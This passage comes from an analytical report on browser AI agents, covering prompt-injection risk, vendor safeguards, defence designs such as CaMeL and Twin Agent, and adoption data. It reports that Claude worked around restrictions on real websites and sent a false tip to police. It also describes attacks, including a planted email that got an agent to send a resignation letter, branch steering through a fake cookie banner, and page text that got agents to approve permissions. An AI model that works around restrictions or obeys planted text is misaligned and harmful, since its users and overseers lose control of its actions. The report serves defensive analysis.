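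The attack is harder with a bank because many sites forbid other pages from embedding them in a frame. The researchers worried more about the reverse, in which a malicious advertisement steals information from the page around it. All the agents saw pages as the logged-in user saw them. Claude for Chrome and Atlas could also read a password that the screen showed only as dots, and Claude for Chrome could run its own scripts inside a page.

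The safest browsers in the study had the most limited agents. Firefox's agent received only the text of a page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid browser agents for now, and Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that they "aren't ready for the public". Microsoft partly funded the research and makes one of the safer browsers, but others can easily check the differences the researchers found.

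Later work suggests that the problem outlasted those versions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five browsers and six models and found that data regularly crossed between sites, sometimes without an attacker. For example, if a user asks the agent to summarize a page and write the summary into a box on that page, the agent may include private information from a frame that belongs to another site. Their proposed guard, which asks the user before data crosses between sites, stopped every such leak in their tests.

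Permission prompts only help if a person answers them. In experiments reported in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text on a web page got browser agents to approve access that the user's task did not mention. With no defence in place, this worked in every attack run of the main evaluation. Office users had to click past macro warnings themselves.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the alarming examples so far are demonstrations. OpenAI trained a model to look for attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. One attack it found was an email telling the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. Independent researchers have also fooled several browser agents after release.

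There is less evidence of criminals using prompt injection. In 2026 Google scanned public web pages for text aimed at AI systems and found mostly pranks and experiments. Reports of criminal tools came later. A scan of public pages also misses any attacks in private email or in documents behind a log-in, and Anthropic and OpenAI both chose a malicious email as their example of prompt injection.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for actual losses. Xu and colleagues had no data from closed insurance claims for AI agents. Losses may be small, but they would also be hard to count, because a payment or message from a hijacked agent comes from the user's own account. The user may think the agent made a mistake or may not notice at all.

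If the attacker lag is counted from 2022, when prompt injection got its name, it is already about four years. For much of that time, though, an attacker who hijacked a chatbot usually gained little more than a strange answer. Browsers with agents that can use a person's log-ins have been widely available only since about 2025, so criminals have had much less time to work out how to make money from them.

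## Restrictions placed on browser agents

Nobody can promise that an AI model will ignore instructions planted on a web page, so the makers of browser agents limit what a hijacked agent can do. Power companies take a similar approach to controllers that obey any command. Employers add their own limits on browser agents, and researchers have designed agents that are hard to control through planted text. Nearly all of these measures make the agent less useful.

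### Steps the agent cannot take alone

Three of the main consumer browser agents are ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers; the Claude in Chrome extension; and auto browse, which lets Google's Gemini work in the user's own Chrome tabs. The table draws on the help pages *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (OpenAI), *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (Anthropic) and *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* (Google).

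| Step | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Chrome auto browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a new site | Asks by default | Depends on the mode the user picks | Keeps to sites relevant to the task |
| Signing in | User types the password into a form the model cannot see | A password manager can do it | Google's password manager can do it, with permission |
| Paying | Asks for confirmation | Never does it | User does the last step |
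| Creating an account | Asks for confirmation | Never does it | User does it |

Chrome also shows the user a plan before the task starts, and is meant to ask again before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or opens a site with very sensitive financial or health information. A confirmation request would have stopped the resignation letter in OpenAI's test if the user had read the request. However, the agent has to wait until somebody answers.

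The makers word these promises carefully. ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" and Gemini "aims to ask", which suggests that the request may depend on the software recognising a risky step. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from completing instructions from emails or web content. Prompt injection makes a model do this, so the rule can only be as strong as the model's resistance to attack.

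Other limits do not depend on the model's judgement. OpenAI's browser Atlas, which the company closed in August 2026, had a *logged-out mode* in which the agent had none of the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in to websites. In this mode, a hijacked agent could not read the user's email or buy anything from their accounts, but the agent also could not do most of the errands people might want one for. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent could not download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer, whether logged in or out.

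Atlas also had a *watched mode* for sensitive sites such as banks, where the agent paused to make sure that the user was watching. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, stopped whenever the user became inactive and refused to transfer money at all. Watching lets the user stop an attack halfway, but an agent saves little time if the user has to watch it pay a bill.

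### How the limits have changed

OpenAI has loosened its limits quickly. In July 2026 the cloud browser worked only on public pages, and OpenAI said a task would stop if a site required a login or a payment. From 25 August it could use sites where the user was signed in, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. On 13 November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay with the user's card. The user checks the merchant, the items and the total, then approves the payment by face or fingerprint. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, says only some American subscribers have it so far.

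When the agent reaches a login page, a second model checks the page for signs of phishing, and the user's password goes to the remote browser without passing through the model. This protects the password, but the account is still at risk because the session stays open for later tasks, and an agent that is already signed in can do harm without the password.

The cloud browser keeps its own cookies, separate from those in the user's ordinary browser, so it can reach only the accounts she has signed in to there. This gives it more access than the logged-out mode but less than an agent that works in the user's own tabs. The separation is inconvenient. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to take over to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. He found the agent's work on signed-in sites fantastic but the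 logins too frustrating.

Anthropic has loosened some restrictions and tightened others. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that the 2025 trial version could not open financial sites and that users had to confirm purchases. Claude may now open financial sites if the user agrees, but it can no longer buy anything. It still can't open adult or pirate sites. In the pilot, limits of this kind helped cut the attack success rate from 23.6 to 11.2 per cent, which is still almost half the original rate.

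Both companies also let users choose how often the agent asks for approval. Claude can ask users to approve its plan and sensitive steps, screen its own actions and ask only when something looks unsafe, or skip approvals altogether. OpenAI offers a similar choice for access to new sites and advises against the most permissive setting. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that the newer version of Claude's side panel starts with self-screening. Anthropic still advises against using the extension for bank accounts, medical information or legal documents, and suggests a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, though most users will probably not set one up.

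Anthropic and Google both tell users they are responsible for whatever the agent does, including mistaken purchases, although a bank or card company may still refund a fraudulent payment.

### Comet and the missing documents

Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, had far fewer visible limits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs every step, to level 5, where the user only observes, and placed Comet at levels 4 to 5, the highest in the index. After the user sent a request, Comet carried on to the end with little chance for the user to step in, while ChatGPT agent asked for approval at points such as a checkout.

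The index found no safety tests of Comet as an agent, no outside testing and no description of a sandbox. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but no results for Comet itself. Security researchers had shown in 2025 that Comet could take commands from text on a web page, and that a specially written web address could extract data from services connected to Comet.

Comet was an extreme case, but missing safety information was common. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across all 30 agents, including 24 of the 40 entries for the five browser agents.

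The index records what companies disclose, and its researchers did not test the products. An empty entry may mean that a safeguard does not exist or that the company did not disclose it. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Comet in early 2026, it refused their planted instruction, so it had some protection, but buyers had no way to judge how much, like the buyers in Anderson's used-car market.

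### Keeping the planner away from the page

A stronger approach is to change the design so that the part of the agent that takes actions never reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle. Once an agent has read something untrusted, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

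- **Action selector:** The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of commands and never sees the results. Planted text can't reach it, but developers have to think of every command in advance.
- **Plan, then execute:** The model decides on its actions before it reads anything untrusted. This suits tasks where the next step does not depend on what the last one turned up.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no. A malicious file can then only misreport itself.
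- **Dual model:** One model plans and acts. A second one, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text, and ordinary software passes its answers along without showing them to the first.
- **Code, then execute:** The planning model writes a complete program, which may call the reading model where necessary.
- **Context minimisation:** The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer, in case the request itself contained an attack.

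For example, under the second design, a calendar assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss commits to reading the calendar and then writing to that one address. A planted calendar entry cannot add another recipient, but it can change what the email says.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe what agents lose under these restrictions but do not measure it. They judge that an email assistant would lose little, because its choice of actions rarely depends on what strangers write. A database assistant would lose more, because it could no longer check whether its results answer the question. They also doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can give reliable guarantees, including one meant to do anything on any website.

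CaMeL, a system published in 2025, follows the fifth design. The woman who wanted a summary of a forum discussion about sheds would get it like this:

1. The planning model sees only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the page, has the reading model summarise it and shows her the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program one line at a time.
3. The reading model goes through the discussion, including the comment telling AI assistants to "like" a post. It can return text but has no way to click on anything.
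4. The software shows her the text.

No line of the program clicks "like", so no comment can cause a click. A comment could still corrupt the summary. For that kind of damage, CaMeL relies on further rules about which data each action may use.

This works well when every action has a clear meaning, such as sending an email to a named person. A browser agent mostly clicks on points on a screen, and the planner can't know where to click without seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the planner write a program in advance that covers every situation it can foresee. The program might ask the reading model whether a cookie banner is visible and choose its next step based on the answer. These programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for simpler office tasks, and many of the lines dealt with situations that never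 arose.

In the main reported result, the agent kept up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. With the protection, the agent completed 62, but it had five attempts at each task, and a task counted if any attempt worked. On the first attempt it completed only 31, or 28 per cent. This is the fairer measure of the protection's effect on performance, because a person who wants a flight booked usually needs the first attempt to work. Foerster and colleagues expect better planning models to narrow the gap.

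Even this agent could be misled. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program already contains an instruction to find and close such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker adds no new action and only fools the agent about what is on the screen. Neither of the extra checks the researchers tried reliably stopped this attack.

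*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) gives up strict separation to keep the agent useful. One agent reads everything but can't act, and the other acts but can't see untrusted text. Before each step, the first may send the second a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test, and a detector blocks hints that look like attacks. The design assumes that a useful hint can be short, while an attack that beats a strong model usually has to be long.

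| Test | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, travel and banking tools | No protection | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | No protection | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Full separation, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

In a test by Hu and colleagues, CaMeL completed half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. They allowed its planner three tries at a working program instead of the usual ten, but CaMeL's developers had reported only about 35 per cent. An agent given no hints fixed no bugs because it could not read the bug reports.

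Twin Agent barely reduced the average share of completed tasks in this comparison, though it cost about twice as much to run in the bug-fixing test. In the tests with the workplace chat program Slack, the share of completed tasks fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent, while it rose in travel and banking.

The attacks in the table were fixed, and fixed attacks tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. Hu and colleagues then wrote attacks designed for Twin Agent. These made the reading agent pass on a malicious hint every time, and the acting agent eventually obeyed in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 per cent. They do not guarantee that a better attacker would not succeed more often, and they did not test the design on web browsing. A false hint of 100 characters, such as the address of a fake shop, could be enough for an attacker on the web.

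Google uses part of the same idea in Chrome. A separate model checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. Google isolates this model from untrusted content, and according to 9to5Google, it receives only a description of the action, such as the type of step, and not the page. After repeated vetoes, control returns to the user. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to carry data from the user's email to an unrelated site. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's planning model still reads the pages.

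### Employers that switch agents off

Employers can block browser agents on their computers. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to do this in a note called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. It is hard to tell how many followed the advice, because companies rarely announce which software they block, and many of the figures on AI use at work come from security vendors that also sell tools for controlling it.

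The makers' default settings have a similar effect to the advice, at least for large customers. Anthropic keeps its Claude in Chrome extension off for organisations on its Enterprise plan until an administrator turns it on. For smaller organisations on its Team plan, the extension is on unless the owner turns it off. Organisations that handle American medical records under Anthropic's special terms also start with it off, and even after they turn it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows some.

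Administrators can also give the agent a list of permitted sites. Anthropic recommends starting with a short list and adding to it over time. This works better against prompt injection than telling the model to be careful, because an attacker has to get text onto one of the approved sites. It does not help if the approved site is the company's email service, since anyone can send email there. The list also turns an open-web agent into a tool for filling in forms on a few systems the company already trusts, much like the restricted product in the decision table.

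Google offers administrators comparable lists for auto browse, but many employees could not use the feature. In May 2026 Google's *Gemini in Chrome* still listed it as unavailable in browsers managed by an organisation, although Google Cloud has announced it for eligible business customers in the United States.

### Anthropic's limit on its own tests

Anthropic imposed a much blunter restriction on itself in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, without any prompt injection. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped.

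Fortune reported that in one case in July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police objected that the company had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

Cutting off internet access prevents such accidents completely, but tests on imitation websites reveal less about how an agent will behave on real ones. The incidents also matter for the limits on products, because a rule that depends on the model's cooperation can fail if an attacker has hijacked the model or if the model is trying too hard to finish its task. A list of permitted sites protects against both when ordinary software enforces it.

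### Whether anyone reads the requests

Confirmation requests are the most common safeguard in these products, but they work only if people read them. There is little direct evidence about whether users of agents read them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, but did not test this. They also point out that even a careful reader can miss an attack, such as private data encoded in invisible characters in a normal-looking email. Checking is even harder on a smartwatch or through a voice assistant.

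Evidence from older technology suggests that someone who has approved many harmless requests will probably approve the next one, even if it is harmful. Office users clicked through macro warnings for twenty years, and people in the simulated bank experiment tended to repeat their earlier choices.

Herley's argument about security advice also applies to checking an agent's plans. Google allows AI Ultra subscribers up to 200 auto browse tasks a day, and each starts with a plan for the user to check. At 15 seconds each, someone who used the full allowance would spend 50 minutes a day reading plans, nearly all of them harmless. Few people will do that for long, and it is reasonable to stop.

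Anthropic has Claude screen its own actions, which reduces the number of approval requests, and the company says this saves time while still checking every action. It may well be safer than asking a user who has stopped reading the requests, but it replaces a person's judgement with that of another model, which an attacker can also try to fool. Anthropic still advises users to supervise Claude closely, or go back to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

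People probably read some approval requests more carefully than others. ChatGPT Wallet shows the buyer a shop, an item and a price, which she can check in a few seconds against what she asked for, and she has an obvious reason to do so. A request to submit a form on an unfamiliar website gives her much less information to check.

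## How far open-web agents have spread

Open-web agents gained millions of users in 2026 but still rarely visit most websites. An agent can read pages and report back, act on a site without signing in (for example, by adding a coat to a shopping basket), or act through the user's own accounts, where a prompt injection can do the most damage. Programs already read a large part of the web, but agents that act made up only about 0.2 per cent of visitors in a November 2026 count. Few counts show how many of those agents were signed in.

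### Reading pages

Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that machines now produce more than half of internet traffic. IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes a figure from Cloudflare, which handles roughly a fifth of web traffic, that puts bots' share of requests to websites at 57.6 per cent. Much of this traffic is unrelated to agents. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, 52 per cent of requests in June 2026 collected material for training AI models, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025.

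Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* gives a better idea of how much AI systems read on request. Bots make 35 per cent of visits to the more than 5,000 websites it covers. Assistants fetching a page to answer a user's question account for 3.8 per cent of those bot visits, or about 1.3 per cent of all visits. The real amount of reading is higher, since assistants often answer from training data or a stored copy of the page without visiting the website.

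### Agents that click and type

Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days on websites that use his detection service. Agents that operate a real browser for a person made up 0.2 per cent of visitors, or about one in 300 once he left out the bots. His service is two months old and has a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they were worried about bots, so the sample is not typical of the web. However, a low number does not help him sell agent detection.

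HUMAN Security, a larger company in the same business, put the figure at about 2 per cent in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*. That is ten times Packer's share, even though HUMAN gave it before the surge of autumn 2026. The two companies must be counting different things on different sites. HUMAN found that retail, media and travel sites received nearly all the automated traffic it studied, and an average weighted towards such sites will be higher.

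Reported growth in agent traffic is large but erratic. According to Fortune (2026), HUMAN reported that traffic from agents that take actions had grown by 7,851 per cent in a year, or roughly eightyfold. Akamai, which carries much of the web's traffic, saw agent traffic decline in December 2025, while requests from AI bots in general rose by 185 million a day. HUMAN's monthly counts rose by 14.8 per cent in June 2026, fell in July and rose by 27 per cent in August.

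Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September. It has its own browser and can fill in forms, book travel and pay. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that agent traffic on the sites HUMAN protects in October was 2.6 times its September level and about eight times its August level. Muse sent 59 per cent of the requests and three OpenAI products about 30 per cent. On 21 October, about six weeks after the launch, Meta said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter of them, or about 2.5 million, used it on any given day.

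Muse grew this fast despite early bad news about its security. On 22 September, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a flaw that Meta had not yet patched or commented on. Muse's traffic nearly quadrupled the following month. Nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the report, but most users evidently either did not hear about the flaw or did not mind. Meta had already published a long account of Muse's safeguards, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), on launch day.

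The number of people using the agents that Google and Microsoft have built into Chrome and Edge is much harder to estimate. In HUMAN's October data, Anthropic was the only company besides Meta and OpenAI with a meaningful share, which suggests that Google's and Microsoft's agents sent few requests. But their counts may be low partly because an agent that works in a person's own browser, from that person's internet address, can be difficult to tell from the person.

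### Agents with the user's accounts

Agents reach the pages where people sign in and pay. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that more than 65 per cent of the customers of the security firm Arkose Labs met agents at logins, registrations or checkouts between July and September 2026. That figure includes every company that saw any agents, and each may have seen very few. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, another security firm, found that AI requests to login pages had risen eightfold in six months.

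Microsoft Clarity, a tool that shows website owners what their visitors do, found that 25 per cent of agent visits reached a checkout and 20 per cent submitted a form. HUMAN found that only 1.9 per cent of agent requests in October went to checkout pages, while 85 per cent went to product and search pages. Both checkout figures could be right, because one visit can include many requests. If a quarter of visits include one checkout request and the average visit has 13 requests, 1.9 per cent of requests go to checkout pages.

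Shopping does not seem to be taking over agents' work. According to HUMAN Security, checkout's share of agent traffic was under 1 per cent in October 2025 and above 2 per cent during the Black Friday sales that year. The October 2026 share was higher than a year earlier but no higher than in the 2025 holiday season. The number of checkout requests still rose sharply because total traffic did.

An agent that reaches a checkout may not be signed in, since many shops let guests buy. In Arkose's data, 97.7 per cent of legitimate agent sessions had no verified identification. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an online marketplace where criminals disguised 414,210 visits as AI agent traffic while testing stolen passwords. In another case, a real agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Counts of agent traffic can therefore be too high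 or too low.

### What people asked Comet to do

The most detailed evidence on agents acting through users' accounts comes from Perplexity's browser, Comet. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet's desktop users from its launch on 9 July 2025 to 22 October. Yang is at Harvard, and the other five researchers worked at Perplexity. They had data on millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries, including ordinary questions. They counted a query as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as the user's calendar.

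Productivity tasks made up 36 per cent of the agentic queries in the study, learning and research 21 per cent, media and entertainment 16 per cent and shopping 10 per cent. Of those who tried the agent, 28 per cent worked in digital technology. Richer countries had many more users per head, with a correlation of 0.85 between a country's income and its agent users per million people (both on a log scale).

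A table in the study's appendix shows how much people let the agent do, as shares of the queries in each category. One query can involve several tasks.

| What the user wanted | Agent searched or filtered | Agent bought or booked |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 71.9% | under 5% |
| Services | 54.5% | 20.2% |
| Flights and transport | 93.4% | 9.5% |
| Lodging | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 73.8% | 25.0% |

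Restaurants have the highest figure in the last column, and canceling a table reservation is usually free. That fits the decision rule, since a mistake there causes a small loss L. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that people enjoy choosing a hotel themselves.

Comet's users let the agent into their inboxes, where any stranger can plant an instruction, much more readily than into their bank accounts. Google Docs, email and LinkedIn, which people normally use while signed in, together accounted for about a third of agentic queries. Investments and banking made up only about 2 per cent, and nearly half of that was on TradingView, a site for viewing price charts.

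The data cannot show why anyone avoided the agent. Someone who feared prompt injection would probably not have installed Comet, and so would not appear in the study. Yang and colleagues excluded business customers, so employers that block such browsers are missing too. They note that early users are probably more at ease with technology than most people, and that the software they used to identify agentic queries makes some mistakes. They give shares and ratios but not the number of agentic queries, so the study cannot show how much of Comet's use was agentic.

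### How much time an agent saves

Perplexity also sells Computer, an agent that works through long tasks on its own. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the company's search product. Yang's co-authors were again from Perplexity. The researchers paired sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one in each product, and treated each pair as two attempts at the same job.

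Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. On the matched tasks it cut completion time by 87 per cent, from 269 minutes to 36, and estimated cost by 94 per cent. Users were also dissatisfied with 55 per cent fewer of its answers.

If these numbers are roughly right, one such task a week would save about 200 hours a year, and the benefit b in the decision rule would be far above the $300 assumed for a home user. The true average is probably lower. The comparison depends on estimates of how long a person with a search tool would have taken, and people who type the same first request may want different things from it. The study also found that Computer's users attempted kinds of work that hardly appeared in their searches, so without the agent they might never have spent the 269 minutes.

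### The end of Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas*, 2025). On 9 July 2026 it announced that it would close Atlas, which shut down on 9 August, less than ten months after its release.

OpenAI presented the closure as a merger of products. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes a single desktop app that combines ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and Atlas. A month earlier, *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push* (Harvey, 2026) had reported the plan and traced it to Sam Altman's worry in late 2025 that the company had too many separate products. In its statement, reproduced in MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, OpenAI thanked users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" and did not mention security.

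OpenAI probably did not close Atlas because it thought agents were too dangerous, since it gave the replacement more powers. Atlas's agent could not download files, but the new app's browser can, and it can also sign in to accounts. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* adds that it works with password managers and that an extension puts ChatGPT inside Chrome. A link to security is still conceivable, because Atlas was the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed their attack.

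The closure is stronger evidence of people's reluctance to change browsers. In May 2026 Comet sent 47 per cent of the agent traffic that HUMAN saw and Atlas 20.3 per cent, according to PPC Land. By October Atlas had gone and Comet's share was 3.6 per cent. Comet's share fell mostly because other agents' traffic grew. HUMAN's monthly changes imply that total agent traffic rose about tenfold between May and October, if July's decline was modest, so Comet probably sent only about a fifth fewer requests in October than in May. Meanwhile Muse and ChatGPT reached people through companies whose apps they already had on their phones.

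### OpenClaw

OpenClaw spread without a large company behind it. It is a free, open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can read email, open files and use a browser, depending on what the owner connects. By the end of January 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than regular use.

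Security researchers soon found thousands of copies of OpenClaw exposed to the internet, and harmful add-ons among those that users shared. Some technology companies barred staff from installing it on work computers, and in March Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies to keep it off theirs. Enthusiasts kept using it at home. It had far wider access than Atlas ever had, and no vendor limited what it could do.

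### Websites that refuse agents

Websites can also try to keep agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping assistant and in March 2026 won a court order barring the assistant from Amazon accounts. A federal appeals court cancelled the order on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

The case turned on who was entering Amazon's computers. American hacking law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. When a Comet user asks for a product, this happens:

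1. The browser on the user's own computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser follows them.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that they also said the ban would harm consumer choice and needlessly limit "a nascent technology". Amazon asked for a rehearing and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid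 To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon may still set rules in its terms of service, and the case has gone back to the lower court. The reasoning depends on Comet running on the shopper's own machine, so a court could treat ChatGPT's cloud browser differently because it requests pages from OpenAI's computers.

Amazon matters a great deal to shopping agents, as 43 per cent of Comet's shopping queries took place there. Amazon's use of the word "reckless" suggests a worry about safety, but it also sells advertising, which is worth less when software views the page instead of a person. Most other sites do little to keep agents out. When DataDome sent 10 kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, 65.3 per cent let all of them through. Sites that do try to block agents have become more active, according to HUMAN's data for May.

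### Mistakes, price and lack of need

Agents also make costly mistakes when no attacker is involved. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of 300 long tasks on computers, phones and websites, describes an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another agent, asked to make several bookings, made one twice and left another out. The three leading models in the test beat people on Linux computers, but the best results were 25.6 percentage points below people's on Macs and 33.5 points below on iPhones.

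Ordinary users have found agents confusing as well. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often did not match what they expected. Both products have since had much better successors, so the findings apply more to 2025 than to today.

Price seems to have mattered for Comet. It was at first available mainly to subscribers paying $200 a month, then from August to those paying $20, and from 2 October to everyone. About 60 per cent of the people who tried the agent during the study did so in its last three weeks, after Comet became free. New users therefore arrived roughly six times as fast as before. The people who had joined first still used it most, making nine times as many agentic queries per head as those who joined in October.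 (Free access also brought publicity, and it ended the waiting list, so price was not the only thing that changed.)

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex, looks at OpenAI's own staff, for whom price plays no part because the company doesn't limit their use. The study treats them as an example of what use could look like with few barriers. Codex started with software, where people can check results fairly easily by running them, whereas they can't test a hotel booking that way before the guest arrives.

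Many people may have no use for an agent. When Atlas came out, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* said it might not yet be worth the effort for most people, since they already had many ways to use ChatGPT. Buying a train ticket takes a few minutes, and an agent that has to stop for a login and a confirmation may not save much time. Packer doubts that most people will want to hand their daily affairs to an agent.

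### Telling fear of attack from the other brakes

All of these obstacles would produce roughly the pattern in the counts, where agents read a lot, act less and make very few payments. Someone who fears prompt injection and someone who fears a double payment will both keep an agent away from their bank account. Traffic figures alone cannot distinguish between these obstacles, but some comparisons could.

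One comparison is between tasks that have the same stakes but expose the agent to different amounts of text written by strangers. An agent that pays the electricity bill on the supplier's own site reads almost nothing that an outsider could have written. An agent that spends the same amount at a marketplace reads reviews and product descriptions from thousands of people. Users should be about equally reluctant to delegate either payment if they mainly fear mistakes, but more reluctant to delegate the marketplace purchase if they fear attacks. The Comet study sorted queries by website and task, so Perplexity has the data to look into this.

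Timing could help too. A publicised attack should temporarily reduce the use of signed-in agents but not the use of agents for reading, while a price cut or a better model should raise both. The Muse flaw is a weak test of this, and it showed no effect from fear of attack. A court ruling that lets an agent into a large shop, as in August, offers a way to measure how much refusals by websites reduce agent use, by comparing Comet's use on Amazon with its use at other shops before and after the ruling.

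The cleanest evidence would come from an experiment. A company could promise a random group of users a refund for any loss from prompt injection, which would bring the share s of the loss they bear close to zero. A second group could get a refund for losses from the agent's own mistakes, and a third a lower price. If only the first group began to use the agent for payments, fear of attack was holding users back. The refund offer would also tell some people about a danger they had never heard of, so a fourth group should get the warning without the refund.

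## What the earlier cases imply for the pace of agent adoption

Nobody has run an experiment that could separate fear of prompt injection from the other reasons people keep agents away from their accounts, so the next best evidence is what happened to older technologies whose flaws were public. Some dates in the table are approximate because several flaws became known gradually.

| Case | Flaw known by | First mass attack | First default restriction | Who bore the loss | Safer substitute | Effect on use |
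|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email attachments | 1997 | 1999 | 2001 | Recipients and employers | Shared folders, later links | Email kept growing, but people stopped mailing programs |
| Office macros | 1995 | 1995–97 | Office 2000, later loosened; 2022 | Victims and their employers | Signed macros | Office kept growing; macros from outside became hard to run |
| Browser plug-ins | 1996 | No single outbreak; criminals were using Java flaws by 2013 | 2004 | Visitors to websites | HTML5, in the 2010s | Plug-ins disappeared and the web grew |
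| Industrial controllers | 2012 at the latest | 2023 | None, but rules for the US grid from 2008 | Utilities and their customers | Secure protocols, rarely used | Plants connected more systems |
| Internet voting | 2004 | None detected | None; officials cancelled the main US project | All voters | Paper ballots | Stopped in many places, about half of votes in Estonia |
| Wi-Fi with WEP | 2000 | 2005, a theft from one retailer | None | Network owners and card holders | WPA, from 2003 | Some firms waited, homes did not |

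Email, Office, the web, networked industrial plants and Wi-Fi all kept spreading despite their security flaws. Internet voting was the exception, and the only case in which one official could stop a whole project and an older method already did the job. In the other cases, gatekeepers mostly removed a feature and kept the rest of the product. Outlook hid attached programs and Chrome dropped Flash, but people kept using email and their browsers.

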